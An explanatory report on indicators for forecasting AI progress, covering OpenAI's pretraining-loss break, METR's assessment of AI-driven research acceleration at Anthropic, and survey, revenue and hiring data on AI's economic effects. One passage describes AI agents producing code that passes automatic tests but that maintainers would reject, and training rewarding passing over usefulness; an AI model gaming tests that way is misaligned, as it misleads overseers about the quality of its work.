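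None of the usual indicators gave much warning of the 2024 break. A forecaster who extended the rate of 6 points a year from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 would have expected a score of about 140 two years later, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. Training compute would not have helped predict the break either, since its growth showed no similar acceleration.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining loss might provide an earlier signal, because a developer can measure it before the later stages of training turn a model into a product. Companies rarely publish it, but in November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released measurements for models going back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, and that we should therefore track progress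 in prediction.

Raschka (2026) explains the calculation in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. The model assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next in a text. The loss, also known as log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If the probabilities for four tokens are 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, and the loss is 1.15. Perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 3.2 equally likely tokens.

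OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own code, which it had kept out of their training, so contamination is less of a concern than with public benchmarks. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and 17% a year after it. Nine months at the new rate would reduce the loss by more than it had fallen since 2022.

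The factor of seven is uncertain because there are so few models. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten, depending on how the analysts fit the trend.

Part of the break could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the loss over a passage totals 250. If the old tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 1.0. A new tokenizer that splits it into 200 larger tokens raises the average to 1.25, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. An uncorrected change would hide real progress before 2026 and so exaggerate the later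 acceleration. Mowshowitz says the philosopher Toby Ord also suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but says OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text.

Loss on a fixed text also depends on the training data, so it is an unfair way to compare models trained on different datasets. Patel and Han scored their models on benchmarks instead for this reason. OpenAI's test text is code, so a model trained on a larger share of code might predict it better without improving at much else.

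gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, the company solved its problems, applied the improvements that had accumulated in the meantime and used compute it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research. If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has used up its backlog.

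Anthropic's figures give gw's account some support. Techkoll reports that METR found Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less distinct, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test data, so a forecaster can compare the slopes of their loss curves but not the levels.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the explanations. If the 2026 models are on the same curve as the older ones, OpenAI simply used more compute. If their loss is below the curve, better methods or data contributed. Results on several kinds of text would show whether the improvement extends beyond code, and the next few models will show whether the fast rate lasts.

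ECI and METR's index showed no matching break in early 2026. On 5 December, METR's researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance to work through a problem step by step, and improvements in that skill can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mostly from this skill until 2025 and then more from pretraining, so that total capability grew fairly steadily. One way to test the hypothesis would be to make models answer immediately, without intermediate steps. If it is right, those scores should show a break in 2026.

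### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's data contain the clearest cases in which loss misleads. In December 2026, Kaplan published the company's loss curve and noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table compares his figures for four OpenAI models, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports them, with Epoch AI's scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
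|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. OpenAI released the two models eleven months apart, but at the 6 points a year typical of models without reasoning, that gain would have taken more than three and a half years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so ranking the models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first.

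Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's index, mostly from internal benchmarks, and the two scales are not directly comparable. But both rank the four models in the same order, with similar gaps, so the result does not seem to depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Three of Anthropic's own models also had nearly equal loss but different scores on the company's index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130, its October 2024 update 133 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140.

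Reinforcement learning can have this effect because, in Raschka's account, it helps a model use knowledge it gained in pretraining. A model that has read thousands of proofs may still answer a mathematics problem immediately and get it wrong. Rewarding it for correct answers makes it more likely to try a method, check the result and start again, without necessarily improving its prediction of the next word in ordinary text.

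Loss is more informative when later training stays the same. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack training for extended reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores about 10 points higher on both indexes. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. A company can therefore use it to predict a stronger product some months before release.

Outsiders get this notice only if the company publishes the loss of unreleased models. OpenAI did so for one internal model, whose loss was even lower than that of its latest release, GPT-6.2 Astra. This suggests at least one more improvement is coming, but nobody can confidently convert the difference in loss into index points, because the effect of reinforcement learning on the new model is unknown. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as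 early as 2027, partly through contributions from AI itself.

### Test scores and useful work

Even an accurate index of benchmark performance can overstate what AI does for its users. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real software problem and runs automatic tests on its solution. In an analysis summarised in METR's *Notes*, the software projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions from recent AI agents. A model whose solutions pass the tests 80% of the time might produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time, at least without human feedback or a better set-up.

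A forecaster could easily handle a constant gap. If maintainers always rejected half of the passing solutions, the benchmark would still show when useful work had doubled. A changing gap is more of a problem. Reinforcement learning against automatic tests rewards solutions that pass, whether or not a maintainer would want them, so scores could rise faster than usefulness. Training on human feedback could have the opposite effect.

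Results also depend on the set-up around a model. Apollo Research made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort developers put into prompts and tools that improve a model's performance. A firm that buys a model and puts little effort into its set-up may get results closer to the low forecast, while the published results come from people who worked hard to get the most out of it. Index scores are therefore a better guide to what a skilled team can do with AI than to what an ordinary office will get from it in the same year.

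## Does AI's share of AI research warn of faster progress?

A capability index can't show a new source of progress until someone has used it to build a better model. AI research automation, the extent to which AI systems do the work of developing better ones, might show it earlier, because research has to speed up before better models start arriving faster.

Suppose AI progress comes in equal steps and the first takes 12 months. If each step produces a system that makes research another 30% faster, the next three steps take about 9, 7 and 5.5 months. A forecaster who extended the pace of the first step would expect all four to take 48 months, but they would take about 34. Fitting the early trend more carefully would not have helped, because the speedup isn't visible until the second step arrives early.

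Research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If each step made the next one 30% harder, this would cancel the speedup from AI, and every step would take 12 months. If each step made the next one 50% harder, progress would slow even as AI did more of the work. Economists' models therefore differ on how strong the feedback is. In some of them, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, automation produces in months the progress that would take many years at the current rate.

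Sarma and colleagues consider the indicator so important because a sudden change is possible. They think AI companies are best placed to track it, and that outsiders' estimates from indirect signals would be far less reliable. They suggest that companies agree on common measures, because a company that publishes such figures alone may help its competitors or attract regulators.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

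METR has had the closest look of any outsider whose findings are public. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

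METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own capability index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

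METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would have raised it by about 80% and everything else by about 20%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the speed-up in late 2025. The rival explanations, more compute for experiments and a one-time gain from reinforcement learning, could therefore account for part of the speed-up.

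Anthropic's researchers still do the most important work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. So the 80% estimate depends largely on METR's judgement.

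Unreleased models made the acceleration easier to see. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and no other change in pace. He considers that reading untenable once the internal models are included, and adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who could see those scores could detect the acceleration before the public could, but only after it had begun.

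### A threshold met by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold that Anthropic's safety policy sets for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if Anthropic sees or expects as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the baseline rate, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

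In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its leading indicators showed an acceleration of less than twofold. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the twofold threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to mean much.

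Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the assessment concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

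A company can act sooner on expectations than on measurements. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, and that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only after it happened. If a company with all of its own data can miss such a change, AI research automation is not yet a dependable leading indicator, even for insiders. Expectations are also harder to check than measurements, and Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

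### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster research

Suppose a research project takes ten hours, with five spent on coding and five on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, it takes half an hour, and the project takes 5.5 hours. The researcher gets through 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8, times as many projects. Even if coding took no time at all, output would only double. In general,

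speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work accelerated ÷ its speed-up + share unchanged)

This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. If so, the total amount of code could at most double, because each project would still need five hours of other work. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Either researchers are using extra code in place of other work, or many of the extra lines are worth less than the old ones.

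Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from the assumption that the lines are comparable, and used a standard economic formula:

research output = (amount of code)^β × (amount of other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. Kwa set it at one half, about the median of the values people told him were reasonable. If AI helps only with code, eight times the code multiplies a researcher's output by √8, or about 2.8.

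The formula assumes a particular value for the elasticity of substitution, so Kwa tried others. The elasticity measures how easily code can substitute for other work, and higher values mean easier substitution.

| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Rise in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
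| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

The result barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time coding, so they must have become extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much, and they have many hours left for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same output.

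The line count is the weak point. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same function, the real increase is 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI to speed up routine code more than important code, Kwa estimates that research output rose by a factor of 1.84 to 2.08.

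Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. In late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, code per person was 2.5 times the old level. Within six months it rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times that level, though the newer models did not seem much wordier than the older ones.

People may also write programs they would never have bothered with before. One of Kwa's examples from METR is a tool that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Researchers may do too much coding with AI because they enjoy it, and some of the new code may be for products instead of research. If code were 1.5 times as long and half of it had almost no value, the eightfold rise would shrink to 2.7-fold, and research output would rise only 1.6-fold. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree, and a single company's line count isn't enough to settle the question.

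### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers still need compute to test their ideas. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55, so a 2.83-fold gain for researchers makes research overall only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take a 3.5-fold gain.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate and concludes that researchers must have become faster still. Her argument has three steps:

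1. Capability grows through both better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally supply 60% of progress and compute growth has not changed, they must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows a range of two to three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up, or four- to ninefold.
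3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. After several months, the necessary gain might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to her result. Kwa's central estimate for the spring is much lower. A 2.5-fold gain for researchers would make research about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms again account for 60% of progress, overall progress would be only 1.4 times as fast. So either AI's contribution grew severalfold by October, or factors other than AI explain more of the doubling than METR thinks.

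Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Davidson is less sure that the acceleration will feed on itself. According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), that depends on whether more capable AI supplies more research labour, whether that labour produces more research without extra compute, and whether more research produces enough further capability.

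Davidson thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that capability gains supply a lot of labour. The findings also count against the prediction by some economists that a shortage of compute would keep labour from speeding up progress much, since the pace of progress seems to have doubled anyway. But the shortage could still limit progress later, and some of the best algorithms may work only at larger scales. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Even if progress did not keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

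### The measures Anthropic publishes

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures that AI companies could report regularly: how much of their AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the companies allocate their compute. In the first figures Anthropic published for its own work, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026).

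AI's share of research work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds research up. If 26% of researchers' work took no time and the rest took as long as before, output would rise by at most 35%. The limit would be a doubling at 50%, a tenfold increase at 90% and a twentyfold increase at 95%. A steady rise in the share could therefore produce little acceleration for some time and then a great deal, at least if progress had to wait for the remaining work.

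Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended Anthropic's series in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. If the trend holds, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of the year. But the last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are small samples of research judgement, but they resemble the remaining work more than a programming benchmark does.

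Surveying staff is an easier way to track automation, but people judge their own speed badly. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain in output, well above Kwa's estimate for the following quarter. The error at Anthropic may be smaller than in the METR experiment, where most developers had little experience with the tools. Even people who judge their speed correctly can misjudge its value, because AI can make someone very fast at tasks that were not worth doing before. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey.

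Anthropic used an earlier staff survey to argue that its models posed little risk. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Controlled experiments now have the opposite bias. When METR (2026) tried to update its measurements of developers, it missed some of the people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI, because developers did not want to risk having to work without it. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound. A forecaster can use surveys as a rough upper limit and experiments as a rough lower one, but the upper limit may be several times the lower.

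Regular figures from several companies would be more useful than either, even if each company defined "AI-led" research a little differently, because a forecaster could watch for changes within each series. Someone independent would still need to check the figures. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through METR's visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, so METR did not verify the allocation.

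## Do changes inside firms predict AI's economic effects?

Faster AI research produces better models sooner, but a better model doesn't raise a bank's productivity until the bank uses it. On one influential view, economic effects follow when firms reorganise work, not when a new capability arrives. If so, someone forecasting wages or productivity should track how firms redesign jobs and retrain staff much more closely than this year's benchmark scores.

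### Electric motors in factories

The best-known evidence for this position is the history of the electric motor, which the economist Paul David told in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Inventors had a working light bulb by 1879, and two years later New York and London each had a generating station. Yet *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) reports that in 1900 only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories. Neither share reached half until the 1920s.

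A steam-powered factory ran on a single large engine. History News Network describes how owners stacked the floors around the engine and used drive belts that all ran at the same speed. The first owners to electrify generally replaced the engine but kept the belts, which saved them little. The large gains came from "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. This let owners build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

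David blamed the delay mainly on the old factories, which still worked well enough that replacing them didn't pay. Architects and engineers also had to work out the new designs for many kinds of plant. Devine (1983) found that output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards, which cut its doubling time from 54 years to 23.

A forecaster who tracked generating stations would have expected the productivity gains from electrification decades too early. Tracking the conversion of factories would have given about the right date but little warning, because conversion and productivity took off at around the same time. On this evidence, reorganisation is closer to a coincident indicator than a leading one.

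Changes at early adopters may give earlier notice of AI's economic effects. In *Gains from Factory Electrification*, Damron (2025) studied North Carolina manufacturers from 1905 to 1926 and found that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not. The effects on workers were mixed. A comparison like this can reveal a gain while adopters are still too few to move the national average.

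### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can even appear to fall at first, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Economists usually calculate it as the growth that extra capital and labour do not explain:

productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Firms that adopt a major new technology have to redesign their processes and train their staff. This work creates a lasting asset, but national accounts miss most of it. While firms are building the asset, they use labour that seems to produce nothing, so measured productivity is too low. Later the asset raises output without being counted as capital, so measured productivity growth is too high.

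Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work, and output falls to 90. The next year the ten return to production, and the new process raises output to 115. Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 28%, although output is only 15% higher than before the project.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that, counting the hidden assets associated with computer hardware and software, American productivity was 11.3% above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. They cannot observe these assets, so they infer them from share prices. When a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to hidden investment.

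A bubble in share prices would look much the same. This is a serious problem in 2026 because AI has driven so much of the stock market's gains. Nvidia alone accounted for more than 15% of American stock market gains in 2025, according to the *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026), which describes an expert panel's findings.

Flat productivity is consistent with both the J-curve and the view that AI is overrated. But only the J-curve requires firms to be spending heavily on training and redesign during the flat years, so if they are not, hidden investment cannot explain the flat productivity.

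### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the history of electrification to AI. They expect transformative economic effects to take decades, because progress has a separate speed limit at each of four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides of the same title, which are based on the essay.

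| Stage | What happens | Example | What would appear in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new AI methods | Large language models | Benchmark scores, pretraining loss |
| Innovation | Companies build products with them | A code editor with AI | Product launches, first sales |
| Adoption | A person or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps | Survey answers, revenue, usage records |
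| Diffusion | Use spreads through society, and firms, norms and laws adapt | Software tailored to each person | Hours of use, redesigned jobs, eventually productivity |

Narayanan and Kapoor say the argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because firms would still have to learn what to do with them. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so each firm has to do some of this learning for itself. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the share of AI research done by AI is a poor predictor of AI's economic effects, however well it predicts capability.

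Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

Even widespread use of a capable system may not reduce employment. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, once said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, a view he has since withdrawn. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and Prospect reports that the clinic employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made the statement.

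### Could AI agents skip the reorganisation?

The main reply is that an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, might be able to do the factory owner's job. An agent that worked like a remote employee could use the firm's existing software and take instructions by email, so managers would have little to redesign. If they did have to redesign a workflow, agents could map it and write the software to connect its parts.

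The rental price of AI chips offers one way to test this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, Todd estimates that an H100 chip costs about $2 an hour to rent and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. That is 20 cents an hour each, against about $50 for a typical American white-collar worker. If firms could replace office workers with these AI workers, they would bid up the price of computing until most of the gap closed. Rents had risen by 30% in four months, but the gap was still about 250-fold. Because GPT-5 is not equivalent to an office worker, the gap reflects the model's limits as well as firms' slow reorganisation.

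Todd also describes a survey of 18 Anthropic researchers about the company's Mythos Preview model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. So even at the company that built the model, most of those who saw replacement as a real possibility expected it to require preparation first.

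Generative AI has spread quickly by historical standards since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. About 40% of American adults used it within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a computer cost far more and that most people used AI only occasionally. They put generative AI's share of work hours in August 2024 at 0.5% to 3.5%.

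Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The Census Bureau asks American businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% had used it to produce goods or services in September 2023, and about 10% had by late 2025. The bureau then broadened the question, and under the new wording, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace of about eight percentage points a year, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029. Electric motors took at least twenty years to go from under 5% of factory drive to half.

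But a firm counts as a user if one employee used a chatbot for one task, whereas the figure for motors measures the share of work that motors did. AI adoption looks slower when measured by intensity of use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it daily in the previous week. Daily use had grown by 32% in a year, about the same rate as use of any kind. If AI agents were already sparing firms across the economy the need to reorganise, daily use should have grown faster than overall use.

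These figures predate the strongest agents, and revenue growth gives the reply more support. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic. Allen suggests that a few fields, such as software engineering, might use enough AI to justify the industry's investment. Agents may spread through programming with little reorganisation, since the work is already digital and a computer can check much of it.

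### What counts as using AI?

Estimates of AI adoption in the United States at the end of 2025 ranged from 18% to 78%, depending on the survey. The Census Bureau estimated that 18% of firms used AI. Another survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI at work, and a survey of executives found that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that use AI.

Weighting firms by number of employees explains some of the difference. Suppose 99 firms have 10 employees each and one firm has 990. If only the largest uses AI, then 1% of firms use it, but half of all employees work at a firm that does. Employment in the United States is similarly concentrated, with 0.9% of firms employing 56% of workers.

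Allen thinks that differences in who is sampled and how firms are weighted probably explain most of the gap, but another Census figure casts doubt on this. Bonney and colleagues (2026) found in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that weighting by employment raised the bureau's figure from 18% to only 32%, which is still 46 percentage points below the executives' figure. Executives may know more about AI use in their firms than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may feel pressure to report it.

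Survey wording also has a large effect on measured AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about using AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", which also covers uses such as marketing and accounting. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that measured use rose from about 10% to 17%. Allen reports that it rose by 159% in manufacturing, compared with 47% in professional services. Several early papers had taken the low figures from the old question as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

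Even the new question may miss many firms that use AI. The European Union's survey lists eight AI technologies and asks whether a firm uses any of them for any purpose. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it in production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the American figure for early 2025 and estimated that 34% of American firms used AI, twice the share the new question found.

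In October 2026 the wording changed again, after a presidential order required federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) notes that the question still explains the old name but also gives a new list of examples. The share of firms answering "do not know", which had been 10% to 11% at the end of 2025, then rose, according to *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (International Business Times UK, 2026).

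A forecaster should therefore compare figures only when the survey question's wording is the same, and even then should not react to a few surveys. In September 2025 a widely shared chart showed AI use at large firms falling from about 14% to 12%. After the question was reworded, use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, so the dip was a poor predictor of the following year.

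### Comparing the measures

The best measure for forecasting AI's economic effects would track how firms change their work, but the most regularly collected data only show whether they use AI. The timings in the table are partly judgement, because no measure has yet covered a full cycle from adoption to measured effects.

| Measure | Latest figure | Lead or lag | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official surveys of firm use | 24.6% of American firms, early October 2026 | Leads economic effects by an unknown interval | Sensitive to wording, and counts trivial use |
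| Depth of use | 57% of adopting firms use AI in three or fewer functions, winter 2025–26 | Lags first use, and is closer to the effects | Infrequent and self-reported |
| AI company revenue | Eightfold annualised growth, early 2026 | Coincident with use | A few heavy users can drive it |
| Usage data from AI labs | 5.8 million American workers affected, July 2026 estimate | Coincident with use | One company's customers may be unusual |
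| Job postings | Entry-level share 3–8% below average in industries that use AI heavily, year to June 2026 | Leads employment, perhaps by a few months | Also responds to interest rates and past over-hiring |
| Redesigned workflows | No regular official count | Should lead productivity | Firms rarely report it, and definitions vary |

Firms' plans give some advance notice of the AI use that the official survey later records. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% were. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to use it within six months. By early October, actual use was slightly above that range. Plans seem to predict the share of firms using AI quite well, but they do not show how much work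 will change.

Revenue is hard to inflate, since customers have to pay, and heavy users add more to it than light ones. It is still an imperfect measure of use, because a price cut can hide growing use, and a company can raise its revenue by winning customers from a rival without adding to total use.

Usage records from AI companies show which occupations use AI, which surveys of firms do not. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to compare wages in 321 occupations before and after 2023. In occupations with heavy use, real wage growth fell by 6.7%, with no detectable effect on employment. It fell by 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect for top earners. This pattern is a little surprising because finance and professional firms have adopted AI most. Other changes in low-paid work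 after the pandemic could have contributed to it.

Job postings can also show firms preparing for AI. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, found that employers' demand for AI fluency had risen 11-fold since 2022. That demand must have started from a low base, and asking applicants for a skill is a much smaller change than redesigning their jobs.

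### What the economy shows so far

The Stanford panel that Constantin describes found no sign of AI's effects in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way".

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves did so for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

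The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expect a 0.5% rise in employment. The expected productivity gain is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be easy to miss in national figures. So the lack of a visible effect so far is weak evidence against the executives' forecast, but it counts against forecasts of large effects by now.

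The Census Bureau has asked firms how AI affected their total employment. In early 2024, 2.8% reported an increase, 2.6% a decrease and 94.6% no change. Two years later, the shares were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%. Many more firms were using AI by then, but there was no sign of wider effects on staffing.

The strongest sign of an effect on jobs is in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The report found about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers are mostly hiring fewer white-collar workers rather than laying them off.

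How much of this gap is due to AI depends partly on the trend line. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the expected total, and all of it would appear if growth since 2019 had been two thirds of a percentage point a year below the old trend. The timing also fits poorly with AI as the only cause, because the decline began in spring 2023, and that September only 3.7% of firms were using AI to produce goods or services. Irwin and Brown report that the researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

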